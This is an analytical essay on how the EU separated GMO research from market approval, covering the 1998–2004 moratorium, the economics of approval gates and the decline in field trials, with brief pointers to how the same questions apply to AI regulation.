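# Permitting research while blocking deployment: what European biotech regulation shows, and what it implies for AI

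## How the EU separated GMO research from commercial release

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), first regulated genetic modification on 23 April 1990, when it adopted two directives. One governs work with genetically modified organisms (GMOs) inside laboratories and other closed facilities, and the other governs GMOs that leave them. Under EU law, a GMO is an organism other than a human being whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. The EU has added many related laws since, but the basic arrangement has held for more than thirty years. Scientists may make and study GMOs fairly freely, while companies that want European farmers to grow them must go through a procedure that hardly any crop has passed.

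A deployment gate leaves research on a technology legal but requires permission before anyone sells it or puts it to wide use. Economists, scientists and trade lawyers have argued over the European gate for decades, mostly about whether it reduced the risks that worried its supporters, whether it moved industry out of Europe, and whether it eroded the research it left legal. People who design rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same questions, because several proposals would leave the development of powerful models legal and require permission only for their release.

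### From the laboratory to the field

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which replaced the 1990 directive on release, sets out a "step by step" principle. Developers loosen containment and increase scale gradually, and they take the next step only if evaluation of the earlier steps' effects on health and the environment shows that they can proceed.

Contained use is the first stage. Directive 90/219, since replaced by Directive 2009/41, covers genetically modified micro-organisms, and regulators also apply it to plant cells. It sorts the work into four risk classes. A laboratory doing work in the lowest class can start once it has notified the authorities of its premises, but work in the two highest classes requires consent first. The directive's text does not cover whole plants in a greenhouse, so the 2001 law made an exception for them. Giving a modified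 plant to another laboratory does not count as "placing on the market" if the recipients use it only under stringent containment. In practice, a plant scientist could modify a maize line, grow it to seed in a greenhouse, share it with colleagues, publish the results and file a patent without ever coming under the rules on release.

The next stage is the field trial, an experimental planting outdoors. Part B of Directive 90/220 governed trials until Part B of Directive 2001/18 replaced it. The experimenter sends the authority of the country hosting the trial a technical dossier, an environmental risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority then has 90 days to accept or refuse in writing, not counting time spent waiting for further information or up to 30 days for a public inquiry. Other member states get a summary and may comment but not vote. After the trial, the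 experimenter reports the results, and nothing from the plot may be sold without a separate approval.

The directive treats field trials as both research and release. "Deliberate release" covers any intentional introduction of a GMO into the environment without specific containment, so it includes a few rows of experimental potatoes as well as a thousand hectares of commercial ones. The preamble describes release at the research stage as a necessary step, in most cases, towards new products, and it rules out market approval for any GMO that has not gone through satisfactory field testing. A breeder therefore cannot skip the trial, which faces stricter rules than the earlier greenhouse work. The trial needs a government's written consent, the government has to consult the public, and information about every release is open to anyone. A national government that disliked GM crops had no say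 over research in a university greenhouse beyond the ordinary safety rules, but it had considerable say over whether the same plant could be grown outdoors.

### Market approval, and how a file gets stuck

The top rung is market approval, under Part C of the release directive and, for food and feed, under Regulation 1829/2003. "Placing on the market" means making a product available to third parties, for money or for nothing, and it includes import. A shipload of American soybeans needs permission just as a bag of seed does. But the permissions are separate. As the European Commission's *GMO authorisation* explains, a company that wants to sell a GMO in Europe as food or feed, without anyone growing it there, need apply only for that. (The Commission is the EU's executive.)

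Under Part C, the company applies to the authority of the country where it first wants to sell. That authority has 90 days to write an assessment report. If the report is favourable, the other countries and the Commission have 60 days to object. If nobody objects, or if they settle their differences within 105 days, the first country gives its consent, and the product can be sold across the EU for up to ten years. If an objection remains unresolved, the member states decide together at EU level, which is what usually happened. The European Commission's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004) lists all 18 approvals under the 1990 directive, and only three, all for carnations, went through on one country's consent without objections.

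The food and feed regulation of 2003 is more centralised. The company still files with a national authority (European Commission, 2015), but the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific risk assessor, evaluates the product for the whole Union. The Commission then drafts a decision, and a committee of officials from the member states votes on it by qualified majority. Today that means at least 55 per cent of the states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Approving and rejecting the draft both require this majority, so if neither side reaches it, the result is "no opinion". Abstaining helps neither side reach the majority, which makes it a comfortable choice for a government with a divided public.

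Bt11 sweetcorn, made by the Swiss company Syngenta, went through an earlier version of this procedure. Bt11 is a maize line that makes its own insecticidal protein and tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. The EU had approved the grain for import and processing in April 1998, but selling the sweetcorn as a vegetable required separate permission under a 1997 regulation on novel foods. The Dutch authority completed its initial assessment on 27 April 2000, and the EU's Scientific Committee for Food, whose work on GMOs EFSA later took over, gave its opinion on 13 March 2002. National officials voted on 8 December 2003 without reaching a qualified majority. On 28 January 2004 the Commission passed the file to the Council of national ministers, which had three months to adopt or reject it. According to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn*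 (2004), the ministers could not reach a qualified majority either way, so the decision fell to the Commission. It authorised the sweetcorn for eating but not for growing on 19 May 2004, just over four years after the Dutch assessment.

When governments deadlock on an application, the decision legally passes to the Commission. In its 2015 review of GMO decision-making (available on EU Monitor), the Commission accepted that where the law prohibits a product until it is authorised, the authorising body must approve or refuse a valid request within a reasonable time. A European Parliament summary describes the Commission as systematically having to decide on GMOs without the member states' support. This leaves the Commission solely responsible for each unpopular approval, which gives it a reason to delay. It granted no authorisations for some months before April 2015, while it carried out the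 review, and then approved a batch together, as the press release *Commission authorises 17 GMOs* (2015) records. All of them had received "no opinion" both in the ordinary committee and in the appeal committee, which now does the Council's old job. None of the decisions covered cultivation.

Import applications tend to be approved eventually, partly because European livestock farmers need the feed. *Happy 20th anniversary Mr. Juncker!* (2017), by Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, counts 28 GMOs that the Commission authorised between November 2014 and October 2017, a period in which Parliament passed twenty objections. The Greens oppose these approvals and have no reason to undercount them, but the Commission's own releases support the general picture. Applications to grow crops in Europe fared much worse. One for Ms8/Rf3, a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape meant for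 both import and cultivation, reached the Commission in January 1997, won a favourable scientific opinion in May 1998 and was still pending in January 2004.

Since 2004, EU rules have required a label on highly refined oil from GM maize, even where no test can find modified DNA in it, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM maize. Imported GM feed could therefore enter the food chain in bulk without shoppers seeing a GM label, which probably made it easier for governments to accept than GM fields near villages.

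### The moratorium and its dates

The 1990 directive on release took effect in October 1991, and for some years approvals came slowly but without much controversy. The first, in December 1992, was for a vaccine against Aujeszky's disease, a viral illness of pigs. A herbicide-tolerant tobacco followed in June 1994, and Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybeans were approved for import and processing in April 1996. On 22 April 1998, the Commission cleared three maize lines and an oilseed rape. The last two approvals under the directive, both for carnations, came on 20 October 1998.

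Some countries were already blocking GMOs by then. The 1990 directive had a safeguard clause that let a government provisionally ban an approved GMO if it had good reason to think the product dangerous. Governments used it nine times between 1997 and 2001: Austria three times, France twice, and Germany, Greece, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom once each. The EU's scientific committees examined the evidence behind each ban and never found anything new that would justify overturning the original approval. France also held up two oilseed rapes. The Commission had decided in favour of both in June 1997, but the final consent had to come from France, which had received the applications, and France never issued it.

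Environment ministers took up the revision of the directive on 24 and 25 June 1999. France asked for a formal moratorium on new approvals, but The Independent reported that ministers rejected it after Britain objected that it would be illegal. Ministers instead issued two political statements. The text is in the Danish parliament's records as Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). In one, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg urged the Commission to submit full draft rules on labelling and traceability without delay, and said they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted such rules. In the other, Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden promised to take "a thoroughly precautionary approach" and to approve no product until someone had demonstrated that it had no adverse effect.

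The five countries in the first group had enough votes to stop the Council from approving anything. Council votes were weighted at the time, and a qualified majority took 62 of 87, while the five held 30. They did not have enough votes to reject an application, and the Commission could in principle have decided alone, as it later did with the sweetcorn, but it did not do so for almost five years. Thirteen applications were pending when the 1990 directive lapsed, according to the Commission answers in Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU*.

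No law imposed this halt. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOs* (1999) quotes the German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, saying it would be "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that". CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* reports that the Commission continued to deny there had been any ban on safe GMOs. The denial was correct in a narrow sense, because companies could still apply throughout and the scientific committees kept issuing opinions, many of them favourable. Some food approvals also continued, because the novel foods regulation had a simplified route for products "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. Oils from three more GM rapeseeds and two GM cottons entered the market that way between November 1999 and December 2002.

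Accounts of the moratorium give different start dates because approvals stopped after 20 October 1998, but governments didn't announce a policy of stopping them until June 1999. The World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that later heard a complaint against the EU used the second date. The United States Trade Representative's case summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, gives the panel's period as June 1999 to August 2003, which is when the WTO set up the panel, not when approvals resumed. Approval dates better reflect what companies experienced. By that measure, the de facto moratorium lasted five years and seven months, from 20 October 1998 to the sweetcorn decision of 19 May 2004.

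Both ministerial statements appealed to the precautionary principle. This principle, part of the EU's treaties since 1993, allows public authorities to act against a possible harm before science has settled whether the harm is real. The disagreement was over how much doubt justifies how much delay, which the principle does not specify. Article 1 of Directive 2001/18 makes the principle the basis of the whole law. The directive applies it by requiring a risk assessment for each GMO, a gradual move outdoors, monitoring afterwards, and consent only once the authority is satisfied that the release will be safe. A company with good data can hope to meet these requirements. The seven governments' test, a demonstration that there is no adverse effect at all, is much harder to meet if read literally, because no finite set of trials can prove that harm never occurs.

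### New rules, national opt-outs and a court ruling

The governments got the laws they had asked for. Directive 2001/18 applied from 17 October 2002. Regulation 1829/2003 on food and feed took effect in November 2003 and, according to SeedQuest, a seed-industry news service, applied from April 2004 after a transition. A companion regulation, 1830/2003, covered traceability and labelling. The conditions for lifting the moratorium were formally met, and import approvals resumed in May 2004.

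Cultivation stayed contentious. Directive 2001/18 barred member states from obstructing a GMO that the EU had properly authorised, except through the safeguard procedure, which required evidence of risk. Many governments objected to GM crops for other reasons and had no honest legal way to act on them. Directive 2015/412, which the Commission proposed in 2010, lets a country restrict or ban the growing of an authorised GMO on its territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that the crop is dangerous. Just before the October 2015 deadline for using this option on existing crops and applications, 15 of the then 28 member states had opted out and more were preparing to, according to Greens/EFA's *GMO authorisation*. The opt-outs cover only planting. In April 2015 the Commission proposed a similar freedom for the use of GM food and feed, but it never became law, so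 a government that bans the growing of a GM maize must still allow imports of the grain.

New genomic techniques (NGTs), the EU's term for gene editing and related methods, change DNA at chosen places and often leave no foreign DNA behind. It was unclear whether their products were legally GMOs. Directive 2001/18 exempts some older techniques with a long safety record, including mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause mutations throughout the genome and then select useful ones. Many people in plant breeding hoped that gene editing would also be exempt, as a more exact way of making mutations. On 25 July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-528/16 that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since the directive's adoption in 2001. A plant with one deliberately altered DNA letter therefore needed consent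 for a field trial and full market approval, neither of which was required for a plant with many random mutations from radiation.

Inspectors also had no reliable way to enforce the ruling on imports, because a laboratory cannot always tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally. In November 2019, the Council asked the Commission for a study. The Commission published it in April 2021 and concluded that the GMO laws were not fit for regulating such plants. On 5 July 2023, the Commission proposed a new law.

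### The 2026 regulation on new genomic techniques

Parliament approved the Council's version without amendment on 17 June 2026, which by treaty counts as adoption. The law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British agriculture ministry, confirms the number and the dates: publication on 26 June 2026, entry into force on 16 July 2026, and application from 17 July 2028.

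The regulation covers plants that breeders obtain by targeted mutagenesis, which makes changes at chosen places, or by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or one that can be crossed with it. It divides them into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, and the annex to the European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) turns that idea into numbers:

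- Targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert no more than 20 DNA letters at a time, but may delete any number, with at most three such changes in any one protein-coding sequence.
- Cisgenesis may insert longer stretches, provided they already exist in the breeders' gene pool and do not interrupt one of the plant's own genes. An interruption is acceptable only if the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
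- The total may not exceed 20 changes per copy of the basic genome. That allows 40 in an ordinary plant with two copies and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.

The GMO rules no longer apply to a plant that meets these criteria, although its seed bags must carry a label, a public database must list it, and organic farmers may not use it.

A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance cannot be in category 1, however small the edit. The preamble cites resistant weeds and heavier spraying as the reasons for excluding herbicide tolerance, and harm to pollinators and other useful insects as the reason for excluding insecticidal plants. The GM seed industry was built on these two traits. Of the 22 applications before the EU in January 2004, 21 were for plants with one or both, and the other was for a starch potato. Those plants were mostly transgenic, with genes from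 unrelated species, and transgenic crops stay under the old law whatever their traits.

All other eligible plants are category 2. They remain GMOs, so they need authorisation and labelling, and member states can ban their cultivation. However, the data requirements vary with the risk, and approval normally becomes permanent at its first renewal.

For category 1 plants, the reform merges approval for field trials with approval for sale. A breeder who wants to run a field trial asks the national authority to verify that the plant meets the category's criteria, and there is no separate safety assessment. Other countries and the Commission can object only on whether the plant meets those criteria. Once the breeder has a declaration that it does, the declaration covers both the trial and sale across the EU, with no vote on the product's merits after a successful trial. Article 1 still includes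 the precautionary principle, but legislators have decided in advance what it requires for these plants.

The new route covers only plants. According to the preamble, less is known about animals, fungi and micro-organisms. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists the lack of a pathway for farm animals and microbes among the reform's main gaps. No one can use the plant route yet. The European Commission still has to write the detailed rules on what evidence applicants must supply, and it has confirmed that edited plants remain under the existing GMO laws until 17 July 2028. A breeder who wants to plant edited wheat outdoors before then still has to apply under Part B.

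## What economic theory predicts when research is legal but the market is closed

A company developing a modified wheat pays for laboratory work, greenhouse work and field trials years before it can sell any seed. These stages bring in no money themselves, and the company funds them in the hope of a launch. A rule that applies only to the launch therefore changes what each earlier stage is worth, even though those stages remain legal. Economists analyse such decisions by backward induction. They start with the final payoff, allow for the chance that the last step fails, subtract that step's cost, and repeat until they reach the first decision.

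### Working backwards from the market

Suppose a company is considering a new crop trait, such as resistance to a local disease, that it could sell only in Europe. The figures here are invented. Laboratory work would cost €10 million and have a 50% chance of success. If it succeeded, field trials would cost €20 million and also have a 50% chance of success. The approval dossier would then cost €30 million, and the trait would be worth €120 million at launch.

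If regulators approve every trait that passes its trials, good trial results are worth 120 − 30 = 90 to a company. Before the trials, the company can pay 20 for a half chance at that 90, an expected gain of 45 − 20 = 25. Before the laboratory work, it can pay 10 for a half chance at that 25, an expected gain of 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. This gain is small but positive, so the company would start the project.

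If the chance of approval is only 30 per cent, applying brings an expected 36 and costs 30, so good trial results are worth 6. A company that already has them would still apply. A company that has not yet run the trials would spend 20 for a half chance at 6, an expected loss of 17, so it does not run them. It does not start the laboratory work either, because it would never test the resulting plant.

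Delay has much the same effect as refusal. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a payoff ten years away is worth 39 per cent of its face value, so approval that is certain but ten years late reduces the 120 to about 46.

| Value of the project | Approval certain | 30% chance of approval | Approval certain, ten years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| After successful trials | 90 | 6 | 16 |
| Before field trials | 25 | −17 | −12 |
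| Before laboratory work | 2.5 | not started | not started |

This project was marginal, and a more lucrative one would survive. If approval is certain, a trait must be worth 110 at launch to justify starting work on it. If the chance of approval is 30 per cent, it must be worth about 367. Companies facing uncertain approval therefore still have a reason to pursue very valuable traits, but not modestly valuable ones.

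A company's decision also depends on the stage its project has reached, because money already spent no longer counts. An expected delay of eleven months is enough to stop this company from starting laboratory work. If it already has the plant, it will pay for trials unless it expects a delay of more than five and a half years, and if it already has good trial results, it will apply even if it expects to wait fourteen years. Applications can therefore keep arriving for years after companies stop launching new projects, so a count of applications falls later than research does and overstates the current level of research in the meantime.

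A trait with buyers elsewhere can still be worth developing when European approval becomes unlikely. Suppose the trait is worth 240 outside Europe and 60 inside, each market requires a dossier costing 30, and research costs are the same as before. With both markets open, the project is worth 40 at the start. If the chance of European approval falls to 30 per cent, the company drops the European dossier, which would cost 30 for an expected return of 18. The project is still worth 32.5, so the laboratory work goes ahead. But the company has less reason to hold trials in Europe, since it now needs data from the places where farmers will plant the crop.

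### Which research shrinks and which moves

The arithmetic yields four predictions, which counts of trials, patents and papers can test:

- Private research falls more than public research. A company earns its return from sales, while a university scientist's reward is papers, trained students and the next grant, none of which needs market approval. Public work will still suffer where the funder wants a usable crop or expects a company to share the cost.
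- Applied research falls more than basic research. A discovery about how plants resist insects may be useful in conventional breeding or in crops sold abroad, so closing one market removes only part of its value. Fitting a modified potato to Dutch soils has hardly any other use.
- Companies cancel projects for crops that mainly Europeans would buy.
- Companies move projects for crops that the whole world grows, such as maize and soybeans, starting with the field trials.

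The markets for many crops fall somewhere between local and global. Europe grew about half the world's beet sugar around 2000 (Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, 2003, *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*), so a developer of modified sugar beet that was shut out of Europe would lose much but not all of its market.

The example gives a company no reason to move its laboratory, because laboratory work costs 10 anywhere. A move becomes likely only if breeders work better near their trial plots, or if the rules make research more expensive. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who studies drug regulation, mentions in passing that he expects places with cheaper requirements to attract AI laboratories. Some apparent cancellations may be postponements, since a company can keep a promising gene in the freezer cheaply and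 wait to see whether the law changes.

Finding all four patterns would not prove that regulation caused them. If European supermarkets refuse to stock GM food, the payoff at launch falls just as it does when ministers refuse approval, and companies respond in the same way. *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle* (Purnhagen and Wesseler, 2025), a survey of the law and economics of EU biotechnology rules, also reports that companies' responses to stricter regulation depend on their position in the market.

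### When a gate makes companies test more

Other economic models, mostly about medicines, seem to predict the opposite. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether drugs may be sold.) EU rules on GM crops fit this definition. Because a regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would require of itself, Carpenter and Ezell expect approval rules to make firms test more than they otherwise would. They also argue that the main cost of such a system comes from the experiments before the decision, not from the decision itself.

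*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) shows how both effects can hold. In its model, a firm tests a product of unknown quality, launches it, and keeps learning about it while it is on sale. Without regulation, the firm would run no tests, launch at once and never withdraw the product, because it does not bear the harm a bad product causes. A regulator that demands some evidence gives the firm a reason to test. As the standard rises, the firm is at first willing to keep testing through more bad results. Past a certain point, the cost of reaching the standard outweighs the profit from selling the product, and the firm gives up earlier as the standard rises further.

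*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) looks more closely at when firms give up on a product. In its model, the firm knows a little more about its product than the regulator does. In each round, the firm can run another test, whose result the regulator also sees, apply for approval, or withdraw. After a failed test, a firm with a weaker product withdraws if testing and applying would cost more than it could gain from approval. The regulator therefore sees only products whose makers expected a fair chance of approval, and its reputation affects which products those are. Of the 16,723 drugs in the paper's data that had reached clinical development, companies eventually submitted 2,789 to the FDA, about one in six. Most drugs fail for medical reasons, so this share does not measure deterrence, but it does show that a regulator sees only a small part of an industry's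 research. The EU's queue of herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants was probably skewed in a similar way, towards traits that sold well enough abroad to pay for a European dossier.

All these models assume a regulator who responds to evidence. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) treats the regulator as a learner under political pressure who must decide when to stop gathering information and approve. Carpenter and Ting point out that in this model a good product may wait a long time but is always approved eventually. Under the European moratorium, favourable scientific opinions did not lead to approvals. Suppose the company in the worked example could pay 20 for a second round of trials. If good results raised its chance of approval from 30 to 90 per cent, they would add 72 to its expected payoff, and it would run the trials. If ministers were going to abstain whatever the results,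 the extra trials would add nothing. Whether a strict approval rule encourages or discourages research therefore depends on whether evidence can lead to approval.

How strict the approval standard should be depends on who benefits from the product. Where a firm keeps most of the social gain from a good product, Henry and colleagues find that it tests too much, and that making it liable for harm corrects this. Where most of the gain goes to other people, the firm tests too little, and the regulator should accept less evidence before approval than it would if it ran the tests itself. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, conclude that when information is expensive enough, society is better off leaving the decision to the party doing the research. For seeds, Purnhagen and Wesseler report that safety standards applied before sale cost considerably more than liability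 applied afterwards, and so weaken the incentive to invest.

An approval requirement can also increase the payoff from reaching the market. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, ask whether approval rules increase consumers' trust in new products from the start. In the worked example, official approval would cover the 30 spent on a dossier if it raised the trait's value to buyers from 120 to more than 150. European governments hoped for a similar effect when they tied new approvals to labelling and traceability in 1999.

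### The case for waiting

So far, the only benefit described to weigh against the gate's costs is some extra testing. The economic argument for the gate comes from work on dams and wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when the future value of a natural area is uncertain, society should be slower to convert it to a use that cannot be undone. The French economist Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" that year. Waiting keeps both choices open, and economists call the value of being able to choose later, with better information, option value.

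Purnhagen and Wesseler set out a two-period version for GM crops. Release costs I and brings a benefit B₀ now, which is larger than I. In the next period, the benefit is high with probability q and low, at B₁, with probability 1 − q, and β is today's value of one euro next period. An authority that waits sees which case holds and releases the crop only if the news is good. Waiting is better when

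B₁ < [I(1 − qβ) − B₀] / [(1 − q)β].

Since B₀ is larger than I, the right-hand side is always negative, so the condition holds only if the crop does lasting damage that withdrawing it would not stop. A crop that turns out to be useless does not meet it.

For example, suppose release costs 100 and brings 120 now. Next year it is equally likely to bring 200 or do 160 of harm, and β is 0.9. Releasing now is worth 38, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it, but waiting a year is worth 45. Raising the possible gain from 200 to 400 adds 90 to both figures, so waiting is still ahead by 7. Cutting the possible harm to 100 instead raises the value of releasing now to 65 and leaves waiting at 45, so releasing now is better. Economists call this the bad news principle, because of the possible future outcomes, only the bad one affects whether to wait, through its size and likelihood. So even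 if a company is right about a new crop's promise and a campaigner is right about its dangers, the size of the possible gain has no bearing on when to release it.

Nobody knows how large the irreversible harm from a GM crop might be, so Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist at Wageningen University, and several co-authors estimate the crop's benefits and calculate how much irreversible harm society could tolerate before delay became the better choice. To allow for the value of waiting, they divide the reversible benefits by a "hurdle rate" above one, which rises with the uncertainty of those benefits. They then add any irreversible benefits, such as the damage avoided by spraying less pesticide.

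Demont and colleagues applied the method to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet and the 1998 moratorium, using a discount rate of 10.5 per cent. They estimated that the EU was forgoing about 169 million euros a year and could tolerate harm of about 103 million a year, or roughly one euro per household. They concluded that the moratorium was right for sugar beet if the average household valued the possible harm at a euro a year or more, and they doubted that households would value it at less. Their evidence was that Europeans would pay a good deal to avoid GM food. That willingness to pay reflects distaste and perceived risk, and doesn't show whether the beet would do any damage in the field.

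The same method can support a different policy. Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs) and other Benefits*, studied GM maize in the fifteen pre-2004 EU countries. For Dutch herbicide-tolerant maize, each euro of irreversible harm needed about 5.50 euros of benefit to offset it. Even so, the tolerable harm from insect-resistant maize was at least 72 times the environmental gain from using less insecticide and fuel, and they doubted that the real harm could be so large. On that view, the EU should have released the maize at once. But the tolerable harm again came to less than a euro per person across the whole population, because all the benefits would go to a small group of maize farmers. They called the delay for labelling rules wise but costly, and estimated that Spain gained about 135 million euros in five years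 by planting early, while France gave up about 310 million.

These figures depend heavily on the inputs. The French estimate assumes a benefit of about 62 million euros a year, based on a 2004 trial at a single French site. Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2005), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty and the Adoption of Transgenic Crops*, used field trials to value the same kind of maize in France, and found that it would lose farmers 18 million euros a year on maize for animal feed and gain them 1 million on maize for people. If the crop is unprofitable, keeping it off the market forgoes no benefit. For Germany, Wree and Sauer (2016), in *Genetically Modified Herbicide Resistant Rapeseed in Germany*, put the break-even harm at 1.105 billion euros, or 13.80 euros per citizen. This is far more than a euro per household, but much of the difference arises because the German figure covers all future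 years.

The models also assume that information arrives while the authority waits. *Did the Economic Conditions for Bt-maize in the EU Improve* notes that the need for more information was one of the main arguments for the moratorium. Much of that information comes from field trials, so a closed market that gives companies no reason to run trials cuts off the information that was supposed to justify waiting. Carpenter's 2024 paper adds that test results are partly a public good, useful to people other than the firm that paid for them, so society loses more from a cancelled trial than the company does.

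Some risks of a crop become visible only once it is grown commercially. Demont and colleagues cite a series of studies on gene transfer from sugar beet, most of which suggest that trials cannot predict what will happen when ordinary farmers grow the crop. A rare effect on wildlife, or a weed that slowly evolves resistance, may not appear in a three-season trial on a few hectares. An authority would learn very little about such risks by delaying the first release, and more from a limited release that it monitored and could stop. But that release might let the genes escape, and stopping the planting would not bring them back. Europe could instead learn from farmers in the Americas, who were already growing GM crops on a large scale. That works well for questions about yields or food safety, but badly for the worry that pollen from modified beet would reach wild beet in Europe, because soybean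 fields in Iowa provide no evidence about that.

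## Counts of field trials, approvals, patents and papers

Since October 1991, national authorities have sent the European Commission a summary of every application, or notification, for a GMO field trial. The resulting register provides a yearly series that starts well before the moratorium and continues today. It covers the stage of research where the effects of a closed market should appear first. No comparable record exists for laboratory and greenhouse work, so the evidence there comes from patents, papers and research grants.

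### The first rise and fall, 1991 to 2002

Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, classified each summary in the register as of February 2002 and found 1,687 notifications for GM plants. France received more than 500, Italy 272, the United Kingdom 209 and Spain 180. Maize, oilseed rape, sugar beet and potato made up three-quarters of the total. The yearly number peaked in 1998, then fell 76 per cent to 61 in 2001. The EU's research commissioner gave a figure of 88 for 2001 because that count included organisms other than plants.

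Press reports in 2003 put the fall in European GM field trials at 76, 80 or 87 per cent. All three figures come from one study for the Commission and differ mainly in their end year. A *Nature Biotechnology* news story, reposted by GMWatch, a campaign site opposed to GM crops, as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), gives 254 requests for 1998, 61 for 2001 and an estimated 33 for 2002. That is a fall of 76 per cent by 2001 and an estimated 87 per cent by 2002. The Fraunhofer Institute in Karlsruhe, which worked on the study, gave a rounded figure of about 80 per cent since 1998, with no end year, in an announcement carried in CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*. Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003) printed both 80 and 76 but applied the 80 to research projects, whereas the Fraunhofer announcement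 applies it only to field trials.

The 76 per cent figure is the most reliable of the three because it compares two completed years. Menrad (2004), in *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology*, had data up to 2003 and describes a small recovery after 2001, so the estimate of 33 for 2002 looks too low.

The register also shows which kinds of project reached field trials. In European laboratories, Menrad reports, traits that change the product itself, such as starch or oil content, made up 39 per cent of the traits in GM plant projects, and traits that help the farmer, such as herbicide tolerance, made up 38 per cent. In field trials, the farmer's traits made up 77 per cent and the product traits 18 per cent. Plants that make medicines or other health-related compounds accounted for 11 per cent of laboratory projects but only 16 European field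 trials in ten years. American regulators issued 198 permits for such plants between January 1991 and June 2002. Some of this gap would probably exist without any deployment gate. The share of trials aimed at food and industrial quality also fell in the United States, from about 30 per cent in 1995 to 17 per cent in 2001, which Lheureux and Menrad attribute to the difficulty of developing and marketing these plants.

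### Recovery and a longer slide

Twelve of the then fifteen EU member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, missed the October 2002 deadline for writing Directive 2001/18 into national law, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. The number of trials then rose to a second, lower peak in 2006. *When Law Governs Science* (Allmark, 2025), a student thesis, gives 139 trials for that year. *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape* (Ricroch, 2020) gives 124, dating each trial by the day the national authority acknowledged it. The difference could be due to how the two sources date trials or treat withdrawn notifications.

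The number of field-trial notifications in the EU fell after 2006 and did not recover. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counts 868 notifications under the new directive up to 2018, excluding withdrawn ones. By the end of that period the EU received about ten a year. The total is about half the number under the old directive, which was in force for less time.

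| Year | New notifications in the EU | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 254 | GMWatch |
| 2001 | 61 (88 with organisms other than plants) | Lheureux and Menrad |
| 2002 | 33, an estimate and probably too low | GMWatch |
| 2006 | 139 or 124 | Allmark; Ricroch |
| 2014 to 2018 | 8 to 12 a year | Ichim |
| 2022 | 6 | Allmark |

The moratorium cannot directly explain the second fall, because it had ended in 2004. Ricroch blames strict regulation, but the same directive governed trials in 2006, when the number was rising, and in 2012, when it was collapsing. The prospects for selling GM crops, however, had worsened. MON 810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto, was the only GM crop that European farmers could still plant in any quantity, and governments began to ban it: Hungary in 2005, France in 2008, Germany in 2009, Italy and Poland in 2013. As the market shrank, so did the number of countries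 holding trials, from nineteen between 2002 and 2015 to eight between January 2015 and June 2020. France and Germany, which ranked second and third over the whole period, started none in those last years.

No law in France forbids field trials. According to Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, the last one took place in 2013 and nobody has applied since, which they liken to a de facto ban. They describe the end of German trials in 2017 as a political choice by a government hostile to the crops. Trials continued in Spain, which held almost half of the 881 trials that Ricroch counts from 2002 to June 2020. More than half of the 881 were of maize, and farmers in Spain grow nearly all of Europe's GM maize, so trials clustered where a company could hope to sell the seed.

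Companies withdrew further than public institutes, as economic theory predicts. CORDIS reports that in the 1990s large companies ran 65 per cent of trials and small firms 6 per cent, which leaves 29 per cent for public institutes, universities and others. Over ten years, that averages roughly 120 company notifications and 50 others a year. In Ricroch's list of who ran the 48 trials from January 2015 to June 2020, companies ran about ten, or two a year, and public bodies about seven a year. Company trials therefore fell by about 98 per cent and the rest by about 86 per cent. The second fall is harder to explain by lost sales, so something else was also holding public researchers back from field trials.

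### Gene-edited plants in the register

Gene editing has brought some trials back, though they are hard to count because their legal status changed. On 5 June 2018 Rothamsted Research, an English institute, began a trial of camelina, an oilseed plant, edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Seven weeks later, while the crop was still in the field, a Court of Justice ruling made it legally GM, as *Europe's first and last field trial of gene-edited plants?* (Faure and Napier, 2018) describes.

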